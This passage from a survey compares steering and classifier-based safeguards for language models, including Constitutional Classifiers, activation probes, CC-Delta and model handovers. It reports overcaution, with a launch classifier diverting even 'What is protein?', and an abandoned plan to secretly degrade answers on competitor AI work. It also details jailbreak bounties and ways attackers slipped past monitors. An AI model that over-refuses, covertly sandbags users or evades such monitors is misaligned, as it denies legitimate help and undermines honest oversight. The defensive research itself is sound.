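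*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. The team recorded which features were active while the model refused a single request, for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail. Fewer than 100 were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. The team clamped candidates from this group, one at a time, to a value of 12 and kept the one that most reliably increased refusals on a sample of 250 prompts. The table shows its effect at two clamp values, alongside the effect of a written instruction to consider safety.

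| Phi-3 Mini | No defence | Written instruction | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Multi-turn attack success | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The clamp protected the model but severely reduced its ability. The written instruction did better against multi-turn attacks and barely reduced ability. The clamped model also refused many more harmless prompts, but refusals don't explain its lower benchmark scores, because O'Brien and colleagues found none among its benchmark answers. It gave wrong answers instead. On MMLU it chose option C much more often than any other, and at the higher clamp its score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

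Clamping a feature for Western philosophy, which made the model bring up the subject unprompted, could hurt its scores even more than clamping the refusal feature, so the damage was not specific to refusal. Clamping a refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B also lowered its MMLU score, from 68.0% to 59.1%.

O'Brien and colleagues could not explain the damage from clamping, but part of it may come from overlap between features. Their autoencoder had 24,576 features, eight times the number of dimensions in the activation. Only 3,072 directions can all be at right angles to one another in that space, so the features' directions must overlap, and a large change along one also changes how strongly others appear to be present. O'Brien and colleagues suggested clamping only when a separate classifier flagged the prompt as suspect, which would at least leave ordinary requests, such as those for recipes,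 unaffected.

### CC-Delta: choosing features by what a jailbreak changes

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, attributed the earlier disappointing results partly to using only a handful of features. Their method, CC-Delta, often steers with tens or hundreds, which it selects by comparing a harmful request on its own with the same request wrapped in a jailbreak.

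1. Compute the feature values on the tokens of the request itself, in both versions, and average them over those tokens.
2. Subtract the average inside the jailbreak from the average for the plain request. Repeat for every pair.
3. Discard features that differ in more than 95% of the pairs, since these probably reflect the style of the wrapper. Then use a statistical test to discard those that don't shift consistently in one direction.
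4. Rank the remaining features by the size of their median shift divided by its standard deviation, and keep the top n.

Dividing the median shift by the standard deviation in the last step favours consistent shifts over large ones. A feature with a median shift of 2 and a standard deviation of 4 scores 0.5, so it ranks below one with a shift of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, which scores 1. In Llama-3.1-8B, all of the 25 highest-ranked features were weaker inside the jailbreak, and 19 were absent. These jailbreaks seem to work partly by suppressing information about the request that the model would otherwise represent.

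CC-Delta steers a model by adding each selected feature's average shift, multiplied by a chosen strength. Unlike the amount a clamp adds, this amount doesn't depend on the feature's current value. Assogba and colleagues show that the decoder therefore turns the whole change into one fixed vector, which a developer can compute in advance and add to every token except special formatting tokens. The autoencoder is needed only to design the vector. CC-Delta is thus a careful way of building an ordinary steering vector, and it doesn't keep any quantity within limits.

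The tests covered four models. In the table, safety is 100 minus the average harmfulness score that two StrongREJECT judges gave to answers under 12 jailbreaks. The three numbers in each cell are the results with no defence, with the safest setting that lowered any measure of usefulness by at most 10 points, and with the safest setting regardless of usefulness.

| Model | Safety | MMLU | Fluency |
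|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 / 63.3 / 99.6 | 56.8 / 55.8 / 51.8 | 100 / 100 / 19.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 / 70.5 / 98.9 | 72.3 / 69.6 / 41.5 | 100 / 99.9 / 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 / 74.1 / 99.3 | 68.2 / 67.4 / 64.4 | 99.8 / 95.9 / 0.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 / 70.4 / 99.2 | 74.3 / 73.7 / 73.4 | 99.8 / 92.0 / 6.1 |

Assogba and colleagues say that CC-Delta preserves MMLU scores on three of the four models. The exception is evidently Gemma-2-9B, which lost 30.8 points at the strongest setting, while Qwen lost less than one. But MMLU is a poor measure of the damage here. At its strongest setting, Llama still scored 64.4% on MMLU, but its fluency was zero, so it could pick the right letter but not write a readable answer to a harmful request. Its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following unrelated to harm, fell from 84.5% to 29.4%.

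In the middle setting, which is the more realistic one, safety improved by a modest 7 to 17 points, still better than most of the alternatives. Under the same limit, a steering vector built from the same prompts without the autoencoder improved safety less on three of the models and about as much on Gemma-2-9B.

### Moving only the tokens below a boundary

Adding a vector at every token also changes tokens that need no correction. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to select which tokens to steer. They wrote 50 scenarios in which a model has made a mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. The model answered each scenario twice, once with an instruction to report truthfully and once with an instruction to deflect. A linear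 classifier trained on the average activations of these answers supplied a direction v, again of length 1, and a boundary m between dishonest and honest.

Let ρ = h·v be a token's position along that direction. If ρ is at least m, both of the team's methods leave the token alone. Otherwise they do the following:

- Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) moves the token to a fixed target s, by adding (s − ρ)v.
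- Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) reflects it across the boundary, by adding 2α(m − ρ)v. With α = 1 the token ends up as far above m as it was below.

Unlike a cap, both methods move tokens past the boundary, and the settings that worked best moved them far past it. For honesty in Llama-3.3-70B, StMP used α = 4, which moves a token seven times as far above the boundary as it had been below. StTP's target was 36 standard deviations above the honest average. Those standard deviations describe averages over whole answers, which vary less than single tokens, but the target is still far from typical honest text.

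In the main tests, the model received a malicious instruction either to hide its mistakes or to be dismissive towards people in distress. An automated judge scored the answers from 0 to 100 for honesty or compassion, and separately for coherence.

| Llama-3.3-70B | Honesty | Coherence | Compassion | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good instruction, no steering | 93 | 95 | 81 | 94 |
| Malicious instruction, no steering | 24 | 94 | 25 | 88 |
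| Malicious, vector added to every token | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |
| Malicious, StTP | 77 | 87 | 75 | 91 |
| Malicious, StMP | 62 | 89 | 71 | 95 |

All three methods recovered most of the lost compassion and more than half of the lost honesty. Herbster and colleagues got these results by steering the prompt's tokens as well as the answer's. When they steered only the answer's tokens, honesty reached no more than 42, so a large part of the correction happens while the model processes the prompt.

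The advantage of the selective methods is that they preserve more of the model's abilities. Adding the vector lowered scores on all three of the team's capability tests and made the model repeat itself the most in longer conversations. StMP preserved ability best, and StTP did nearly as well except when it steered Llama towards honesty.

The honesty direction also reduced dishonesty from other sources. On MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models contradict their beliefs under pressure, Llama's honesty score rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with StTP and 75.5% with StMP. In a version of Llama that had become broadly misaligned after further training on risky financial advice, the direction taken from the original model raised the score from 46.2% to 79.4% with StTP and 74.6% with StMP. A filter for harmful requests would catch little in such cases, because the fault lies in the model and the user's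 request may be innocent.

### Caps, fixed values and added vectors compared

The table compares what these rules do to the component along v for three tokens. The boundary is 2 for rules that have one.

| Rule | 1 becomes | 1.9 becomes | 5 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap (floor at 2) | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| StTP with target 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| StMP with α = 1 | 3 | 2.1 | 5 |
| Fixed value of 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
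| Added vector of length 3 | 4 | 4.9 | 8 |

Only the first three rules leave the token at 5 unchanged. The fixed value lowers that token, so a clamp meant to strengthen a property can weaken it where it was already strong. The fixed value also erases every difference between tokens along v. The added vector keeps those differences but shifts every token, including those that needed no change. A cap erases differences only below the floor. StMP keeps those differences but reverses their order, so among the tokens it moves, the one that was furthest on the wrong side ends up furthest on the right side.

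Each rule changes the activation only along v in the layer where it acts. That change can still affect the part perpendicular to v in later layers, and a larger change can affect it more. The cap makes the smallest change that satisfies its limit.

Whether a method leaves ordinary activations alone also depends on where they lie relative to the boundary. In Llama, many tokens from everyday tasks fell near or below the honesty boundary although they were not dishonest, and Herbster and colleagues attribute StTP's loss of ability to this. StTP moves a token at 1.9 to 4, whereas a cap would move it by 0.1 and StMP by 0.2. When the boundary is badly placed, a rule whose correction grows with the shortfall does much less harm than one that always moves activations to the same target.

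## Constitutional Classifiers and activation probes: flagging and stopping

An activation cap makes only a small correction when a state is just past the boundary, but a blocking system ends the answer whether the score is slightly or far above the threshold. Its designers therefore have to get both the score and the threshold right. Anthropic has documented this work in unusual detail for two generations of its Constitutional Classifiers, which guard its Claude models mainly against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

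### From written rules to a streaming classifier

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built the first generation of Constitutional Classifiers from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules that sorts subjects into permitted and restricted. The version for chemical weapons permits explaining school chemistry and listing common medicines, and restricts purifying controlled chemicals. The permitted subjects matter because a classifier whose only chemistry examples were restricted could easily learn to flag all chemistry.

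The team turned the rules into training data in four steps.

1. A language model without refusal training writes requests on every subject in the constitution, with harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes accidental refusals.
2. Software rewrites the examples in other languages, in other words and in the form of known jailbreaks, and keeps their labels.
3. A language model invents further attacks from descriptions of known ones.
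4. The team adds harmless requests and answers that contractors supplied.

When a new danger appears, developers can edit the rules, generate new data and retrain, without waiting for real examples of misuse.

The team trained two classifiers on this data, one for prompts and one for streamed answers. At each token, the answer classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and the system stopped the answer once that estimate passed a threshold.

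Because the user reads the text as it appears, the system can neither take back a sentence nor undo a stop, and the training has to reflect this. Let p_t be the estimate after t tokens and m_t the highest estimate so far. Comparing p_t with the correct label at every token makes training stable, but it counts a brief spike as one small error among many, when in use that spike would end the answer. Comparing m_t with the label matches the way the system works in use, but then only the highest-scoring token teaches the classifier anything, and training can become unstable. Sharma and colleagues therefore used a blend,

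(1 − ω)p_t + ω m_t

and raised ω from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. If the estimates for three tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and ω is 0.5, the blended value at the third token is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.45. The earlier spike still counts against the answer.

The team set the thresholds by trying many pairs of values for the two classifiers and keeping the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. On WildChat, refusals could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points for multi-turn conversations and could reach at most 5% for single prompts. On OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful, refusals could rise by at most 5 percentage points.

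### The two systems behind the 2025 results

The best-known figures from 2025 (more than 3,000 hours of human attacks, 0.38 percentage points more refusals and 23.7% more computation) describe two different systems.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype of Constitutional Classifiers, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so "over 3,000 hours" is a cautious figure. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. When the team required roughly full detail, no single report had more than five answers, and no participant got more than six across all their reports.

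But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, which is too much for a commercial product. Many of the most successful reports exploited the automated grader, for instance with very long answers that collected points for general technical detail, so the attackers probably received less dangerous help than their grades suggest. The payment rules could also have lowered the grades, since participants earned their reward at half the full detail and had little reason to push further.

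A programming error made one report look at first like a universal jailbreak. The classifier had correctly flagged the answer, but the error let up to 128 more tokens through when the output should have stopped.

To measure what each part contributed, the team replayed a random sample of the attackers' prompts. With the model's ordinary safety training alone, 14% succeeded. Adding the prompt classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the answer classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%.

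The second system had smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted subjects and a constitution for chemical weapons only. In automated tests, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, and used 23.7% more computation than running Claude unguarded. Nobody spent thousands of hours attacking this version before the original paper appeared. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug-bounty programme for the first generation found one universal jailbreak. The original paper reports none, so the jailbreak presumably came from a later round.

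### Scoring the answer together with its prompt

Further testing showed that two separate classifiers missed some attacks in which the prompt and the answer each looked harmless alone but were clearly harmful when read together. These attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, but it scored 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues were not reassured, because so large a difference between two attacks suggests that someone could find a third that reduces the model's capability even less.

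*Constitutional Classifiers++* addressed this with an exchange classifier, which first scores the prompt, then scores the answer together with the prompt, in small batches of tokens as the model writes them. The existing prompt classifier worked well on whole exchanges without special training. This approach required about 50% more computation than the pair of classifiers it replaced, because a larger model now had to process the answers.

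The team compared four systems by paying people to attack them. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The computation column is scaled so that the separate classifiers' computation equals 100.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Per 1,000 queries | Computation | Production traffic refused |
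|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier's rate is less than half that of the separate classifiers, but the counts are small. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would produce about 4.2 vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time by chance. The three later systems together give stronger evidence of a lower rate, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries compared with the 18 to 19 expected at the old rate.

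Even that comparison is imperfect, because the systems guarded different Claude models. From the two-stage system onwards, the team also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with their marking schemes. The number of queries is also only a rough measure of effort, since one skilled attacker may need far fewer queries than a hundred beginners.

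The time attackers needed is consistent with the rates, at least for the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 attacks on the separate classifiers got answers to all eight questions at half detail, and the people who found those four reported spending an average of 27 hours. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did this, and it took 100 hours.

### A first stage that escalates

A cascade saves compute by running a lightweight classifier on everything and a better one only on what the first one flags. The first classifier's threshold can be low because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal. The first classifier can therefore be fairly weak, as long as it rarely misses harmful content.

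In their earlier work on low-compute probes, Cunningham and colleagues gave the cost as

total = first stage + f × second stage

where f is the share of harmless traffic that reaches the second stage. In the 2026 cascade, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second. With the second stage's cost as 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43, of which the first stage accounts for 77%. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this made the cascade 5.4 times cheaper to run than the exchange classifier, with almost the same rate of vulnerabilities.

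The design's weakness is that the second stage never checks what the first stage lets through. Cunningham and colleagues warned in the earlier work that an attacker might need to fool only the weaker classifier.

None of the paid participants found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, meaning a single attack that gets it to answer all the questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would. But according to a footnote in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The rates in the table therefore cover only the programme's participants, and a more capable group did better against at least one of the four systems. The section on adaptive attacks covers how such attackers fare against several layers at once.

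### Why one high-scoring token should not stop an answer

The first stage accounted for most of the cascade's computation, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe. A probe on a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, even if it reads every layer. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

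The chance of a false alarm grows with each token. If each harmless token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a high score, independently of the others, a system that stopped at the first high score would cut off 18% of harmless 2,000-token answers.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained the probe on averages over a sliding window of 16 tokens. If z_t is the probe's raw score for token t, before the function that turns it into a probability, the smoothed score is

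z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

Suppose one token in a 16-token window scores 8 and the other 15 tokens each score −2. The high score alone corresponds to a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average is (8 − 30)/16 = −1.4, a probability of about 20%. If all 16 tokens score a moderate 2, the average is 2 and the probability is 88%. Harmful text should produce a run of raised scores, which lifts the average more than one isolated high score does. Much shorter and much longer windows both worked less well.

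In use, the system replaces the window with a running average like the one used by the earlier low-compute probes, so it only has to store one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

The second change concerned the labels. Each training exchange has a single label, harmful or harmless, for its whole length. If two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one then turns to weapons, ordinary training would treat that paragraph as harmful in one case and harmless in the other, pushing the probe's estimate for it towards 50%. The Safety Polytope's training labels had a similar problem.

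Cunningham and colleagues solved this by giving each position a weight that grows with its score:

w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s / τ)

The sum runs over all positions s in the exchange, so the weights add to 1. The constant τ (set to 1) controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. The training loss is the weighted sum of the ordinary losses at each position.

For example, an exchange with three smoothed scores of −4, −4 and 3 has weights of about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. If the label is harmful, the ordinary losses are 4.02, 4.02 and 0.05. Training on their plain average, 2.70, would push the probe to raise its scores on the harmless opening. The weighted loss is only 0.06, so the probe can keep giving the opening low scores. If the label is harmless, the third score is a false alarm, and the plain average is 1.03 while the weighted loss is 3.04. The weighting therefore makes the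 loss from a confident false alarm about three times as large, which suits a system in which one alarm ends the answer.

Each change improved the probe on its own, and the two together worked best. Reading all the layers also helped. The test used about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attacks were not in the training data. With the threshold set to give a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the best probe. That is nearly as good as a text classifier that uses much more compute. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

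### Combining the probe with a text classifier

In the final system, the probe reads every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a text classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines their raw scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25. With a final threshold of 0, the answer would continue, because the classifier's score is further from 0 than the probe's.

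Combining classifiers helps most when they make different mistakes. On the attack data, the scores of the probe and the text classifier were less closely correlated than those of two text classifiers, and combining the probe with a text classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. This is consistent with the theorem that activations add nothing to what a perfect reader could get from the text, because real classifiers are far from perfect and the probe draws on the computations of a much larger model than the text classifier does.

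Anthropic also uses probes because, it says, attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its output. But Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the earlier turns of a conversation could make a harmful answer's activations look harmless. Anthropic's probe was trained on different data and may not share this weakness.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, as a shadow deployment, a trial alongside the live service. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Because the probe needs almost no extra computation, the computation formula gives a total of about 0.055, compared with 0.43 for the two-stage cascade. This is about an eighth of the cascade's computation and less than a fortieth of the single exchange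 classifier's. Anthropic puts the extra computation at roughly 1% for traffic to the larger Claude Opus 4.

Paid attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no attack that got the system to answer all eight questions at half detail. If this system had the same vulnerability rate as the separate classifiers, that many attempts would uncover 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. There would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none, so the result is consistent with a real improvement but can't establish one by itself.

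Anthropic's reported 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, overstates the new design's effect. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the first-generation design with newer training and thresholds, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, and two of the intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Most of the drop therefore came before the probe was added. The probe clearly reduced the compute needed. These rates don't show how often harmless users are wrongly stopped, because they count correct and mistaken stops together.

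### Probes for Gemini and the problem of unfamiliar traffic

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports on probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, its commercial model. Such requests are hard to identify because a request to attack a system can closely resemble a request to defend it, and both resemble ordinary programming.

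The team trained most of its probes on short prompts, partly because storing the activations of very long ones is expensive. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, so the team also tested the probes on long prompts padded with entire codebases. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table shows how often each way of combining the token scores produced errors. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token in its average.

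| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe, highest single tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
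| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The first two probes do fairly well on short prompts but are almost useless on long ones, because the extra tokens dilute their averages. The probe that uses the highest-scoring single tokens missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts. The team had set the thresholds on short prompts, and a million tokens offer many more chances of an accidental high score than a few hundred do. The window of ten tokens avoids both problems, for much the same reason as Anthropic's window of 16.

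An attention probe trained on long prompts also worked, missing only 1.3% of the long attacks and flagging 1.2% of the long harmless prompts. But training it took 22 times the resources, so Kramár and colleagues looked for a design that could be trained on short prompts and still work on long ones. They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to try about 2,500 designs. The best of these did about as well as the ten-token window.

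Test traffic also differed from training data in ways other than length, and a good design didn't solve those differences. The ten-token probe missed 26.3% of attacks spread over several turns, although its training data included such conversations, and 42.5% of attacks that another model had rewritten to look innocent. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 13.5% and 20.7% of these two kinds of attack, respectively. But on a set of older jailbreaks, the probe missed only 2.4% and Flash missed 8.7%. No classifier did best on every kind of traffic, so an operator who tests on only one kind can easily choose the wrong classifier.

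Kramár and colleagues ranked the classifiers by a combined error figure that counts a false alarm on everyday traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. By that measure, the ten-token probe had an error of 2.6% and Flash 2.0%. A close variant of the probe had an error of 2.5%, higher than both Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the paper's text describes it as better than all the language models tested. The probe's advantage is its cost, which is more than 10,000 times lower.

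As at Anthropic, a cascade gave the best results. Google's probe has two thresholds. It clears prompts that score below the lower one, flags those above the upper one and sends the uncertain ones to Flash. Anthropic's probe, by contrast, can clear an exchange or escalate it but never refuses on its own. The Gemini cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide. Google has since put probes informed by this work into versions of Gemini that the public uses. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

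### What happens when a classifier fires now

Constitutional Classifiers began as a way to stop an answer. By late 2026, a flag on one of Anthropic's models could lead to a stop or to a handover, in which a less capable model takes over the request. The outcome depends on the subject and the model that received the request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* covers its most capable public models, including Claude Fable 5.2, and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* covers the tier below.

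| Flagged subject | Fable models | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Handover to Opus 4.8 | Handover to Opus 4.8 | Handover to Opus 4.8 |
| Biology with both peaceful and dangerous uses | Handover to Opus 5 | Handover to Opus 5 | No handover |
| Development of leading language models | Handover to Opus 5 | Handover to Opus 5 | No handover |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Stop | Stop | Stop |

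When a classifier flags a conversation in Anthropic's apps, a weaker model takes over automatically unless the user has turned handovers off. The app notifies the user of the change and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. The weaker model has its own safeguards and may also refuse. If handovers are off, the flag pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or send it to another model. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so a flag can come from text the user never typed.

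When a classifier flags a request from a developer's own program, the response stops by default. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the program receives a normal response with the stop reason "refusal" and, in most cases, a category such as "cyber" or "bio". The stop can come before the first word or in the middle of an answer, and Anthropic tells developers to discard any partial text. A refusal that the model itself writes arrives as ordinary text, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. Developers can therefore tell whether a classifier or the model's own training was responsible.

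Developers can also switch on handovers to a second model. If a classifier fires partway through a streamed answer, the second model continues from the text already written, and a marker in the response shows where it took over. For about an hour afterwards, requests in that conversation normally go straight to the second model.

A handover blocks one model and gives the text to another. The user still gets an answer, as with projection, but a handover doesn't alter the first model's activations or look for a nearby safe state. Its safety comes mainly from the second model's lesser ability, so it works only if that model is less dangerous on the subject in question. The choice of second model therefore depends on the subject. Anthropic judges Opus 5 safe enough to take over Fable's biology requests, but sends cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8.

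Because a false alarm now gives the user a weaker answer rather than none, Anthropic could start with very broad classifiers. It launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even asking "What is protein?" triggered a handover to Opus 5. In August, Anthropic rewrote the constitution with more detailed exceptions for harmless uses and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology handovers by about 85%. Fable 5 now answers most questions about lab results and symptoms, while questions about virology and drug design still go to Opus 5.

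For one subject, Anthropic first chose to change the model's behaviour and let it continue. The original system card for Fable 5, quoted by Willison (2026), described safeguards against helping competitors develop leading language models. When a classifier detected such work, the system would, without telling the user, make Fable less effective by altering the prompt, adding steering vectors or making small changes to the weights. This design used a classifier to trigger steering in a commercial product, but it was meant to make answers worse rather than safe and useful. Researchers objected strongly to the secrecy. Anthropic abandoned the plan the day after the release, and the revised Anthropic *System Card* (2026) of 11 June describes a visible handover to an Opus model instead.

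## Experiments that compare changing and stopping directly

Anthropic's abandoned plan for Fable 5 used a classifier to decide when to steer the model. A defence meant to protect users could do the same, but its classifier could also stop the answer. The fairest comparison of steering and stopping uses the same detector and threshold for both. Simple arithmetic shows in advance much of what such an experiment can find.

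### What the arithmetic allows

Consider harmful requests that an unprotected model would answer. Let m be the share that the detector misses. Let f be the share of detected requests for which the model still writes something harmful after steering. The share that ends in harm is then

- with blocking: m
- with gated steering: m + (1 − m)f

If the detector misses 5% of unsafe cases and steering fails on 10% of those it catches, blocking lets through 5% and steering lets through 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14.5%. Steering that relies on the same detector can match blocking only if it never fails. Both can act after the user has already read something harmful, because both wait for the detector.

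Lowering the threshold so that the detector misses less doesn't always let steering match blocking. The formula for steering can also be written as f + m(1 − f), which is never below f. If f is 10%, the total is at least 10% at any threshold. If f is 2%, steering could match blocking's 5%, but only at a threshold where the detector misses about 3% instead of 5%, and that threshold would also flag more harmless requests.

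Steering may be the better choice if it does less damage to harmless requests. If the detector flags a share a of these requests and steering spoils a share g of the flagged answers, steering spoils a × g of all harmless answers, compared with a for blocking. Suppose steering uses the lower threshold, which doubles the false alarms from 1% to 2%. It then spoils fewer harmless answers than blocking at the higher threshold as long as g is below 50%.

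Steering can also act without an alarm to trigger it. Adding a vector to every token, or changing the weights as rerouting does, involves no threshold that an attack could stay below, so the formula doesn't apply.

### One alarm, followed by steering or by a refusal

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) compares gated steering with blocking on Falcon-Mamba-7B. This model carries information from token to token in a running state, whereas most language models use a mechanism called attention. A linear probe scores each prompt once. If the probe fires, the gate pushes the model along a refusal direction at several layers throughout the answer. The blocking system uses the same probe and threshold but returns a fixed refusal message. The harmless prompts in the table come from the hard part of OR-Bench.

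| Falcon-Mamba-7B | Attack success | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 32.5% |
| Fixed refusal | 0% | 47.5% |
| Gated steering | 0% | 46.3% |

The probe wrongly flagged 21% of the harmless prompts, and the steered model refused 94% of those (g = 0.94 in the notation above). Steering therefore avoided a refusal on only 6% of the flagged prompts, or about 1.3% of all the harmless prompts, which accounts for the whole difference between the two systems. This is unsurprising, because this steering works by making the model refuse, so it can hardly help a harmless user whom the detector has flagged. Bosco and Srinivasan say that their gate adds no protection of its own.

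They scored this comparison by searching for refusal phrases, which can misjudge steered answers. But when they regenerated 50 of the gate's answers and had a separate automated judge score them, the judge agreed with the phrase search on all 50.

Other attacks did get past the steering. The next table covers three families of jailbreak, with harmless prompts from XSTest.

| Falcon-Mamba-7B | Injected opening | Role-play | Fiction | Harmless prompts refused |
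|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.0% | 81.5% | 87.0% | 12.0% |
| Steering on every prompt | 5.0% | 30.0% | 16.5% | 86.0% |
| Steering only after an alarm | 5.0% | 30.0% | 16.5% | 12.0% |

The detector greatly reduced refusals of harmless prompts but made no difference to attackers. The defended model refused 86% of harmless prompts without the detector, and no more than the undefended model once the detector was added. This was an easy test, though, because the detector had been trained on harmless prompts of the same kind.

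Steering every prompt stopped no more attacks than steering only the flagged ones, so the detector was probably missing very little. The attacks that still succeeded therefore did so because steering failed, and answering every flagged prompt with a fixed refusal would presumably have brought all three attack success rates close to zero.

The role-play answers show how steering can fail even after the detector correctly flags an attack. Of 200 steered answers, 169 opened with a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model does not promote illegal activity, but some of these then helped anyway. A fixed refusal avoids this because it ends without answering the request. On Mistral-7B, steering raised the success rate of role-play attacks from 63.5% to 78.0%.

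Steering towards refusal also requires a model that has learned to refuse. Codestral-Mamba, a programming model with little safety training, rarely refuses. A probe on its activations fired on every jailbroken harmful request that Bosco and Srinivasan tried, but steering did not produce a refusal at any strength. Weak steering changed nothing, and stronger steering turned the text into nonsense. An operator could still have used the probe to detect these requests and return a fixed message.

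### Rewriting the answer, or steering harder

A flagged answer can also go back to the model for correction. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, tested this alongside blocking and steering. They started with a version of Qwen2.5-14B trained to behave more safely through direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Further training on harmless instructions then removed much of that safety, raising the average success rate of two jailbreaks from 5.8% to 50.0%.

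A probe on a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored each finished exchange. If the score exceeded a threshold, the system either replaced the answer with a refusal or prompted the original model to rewrite it safely.

| Response to an alarm | Attack success | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 10.8% |
| Refusal | 4.2% | 12.4% |
| Safe rewrite | 4.2% | 12.0% |

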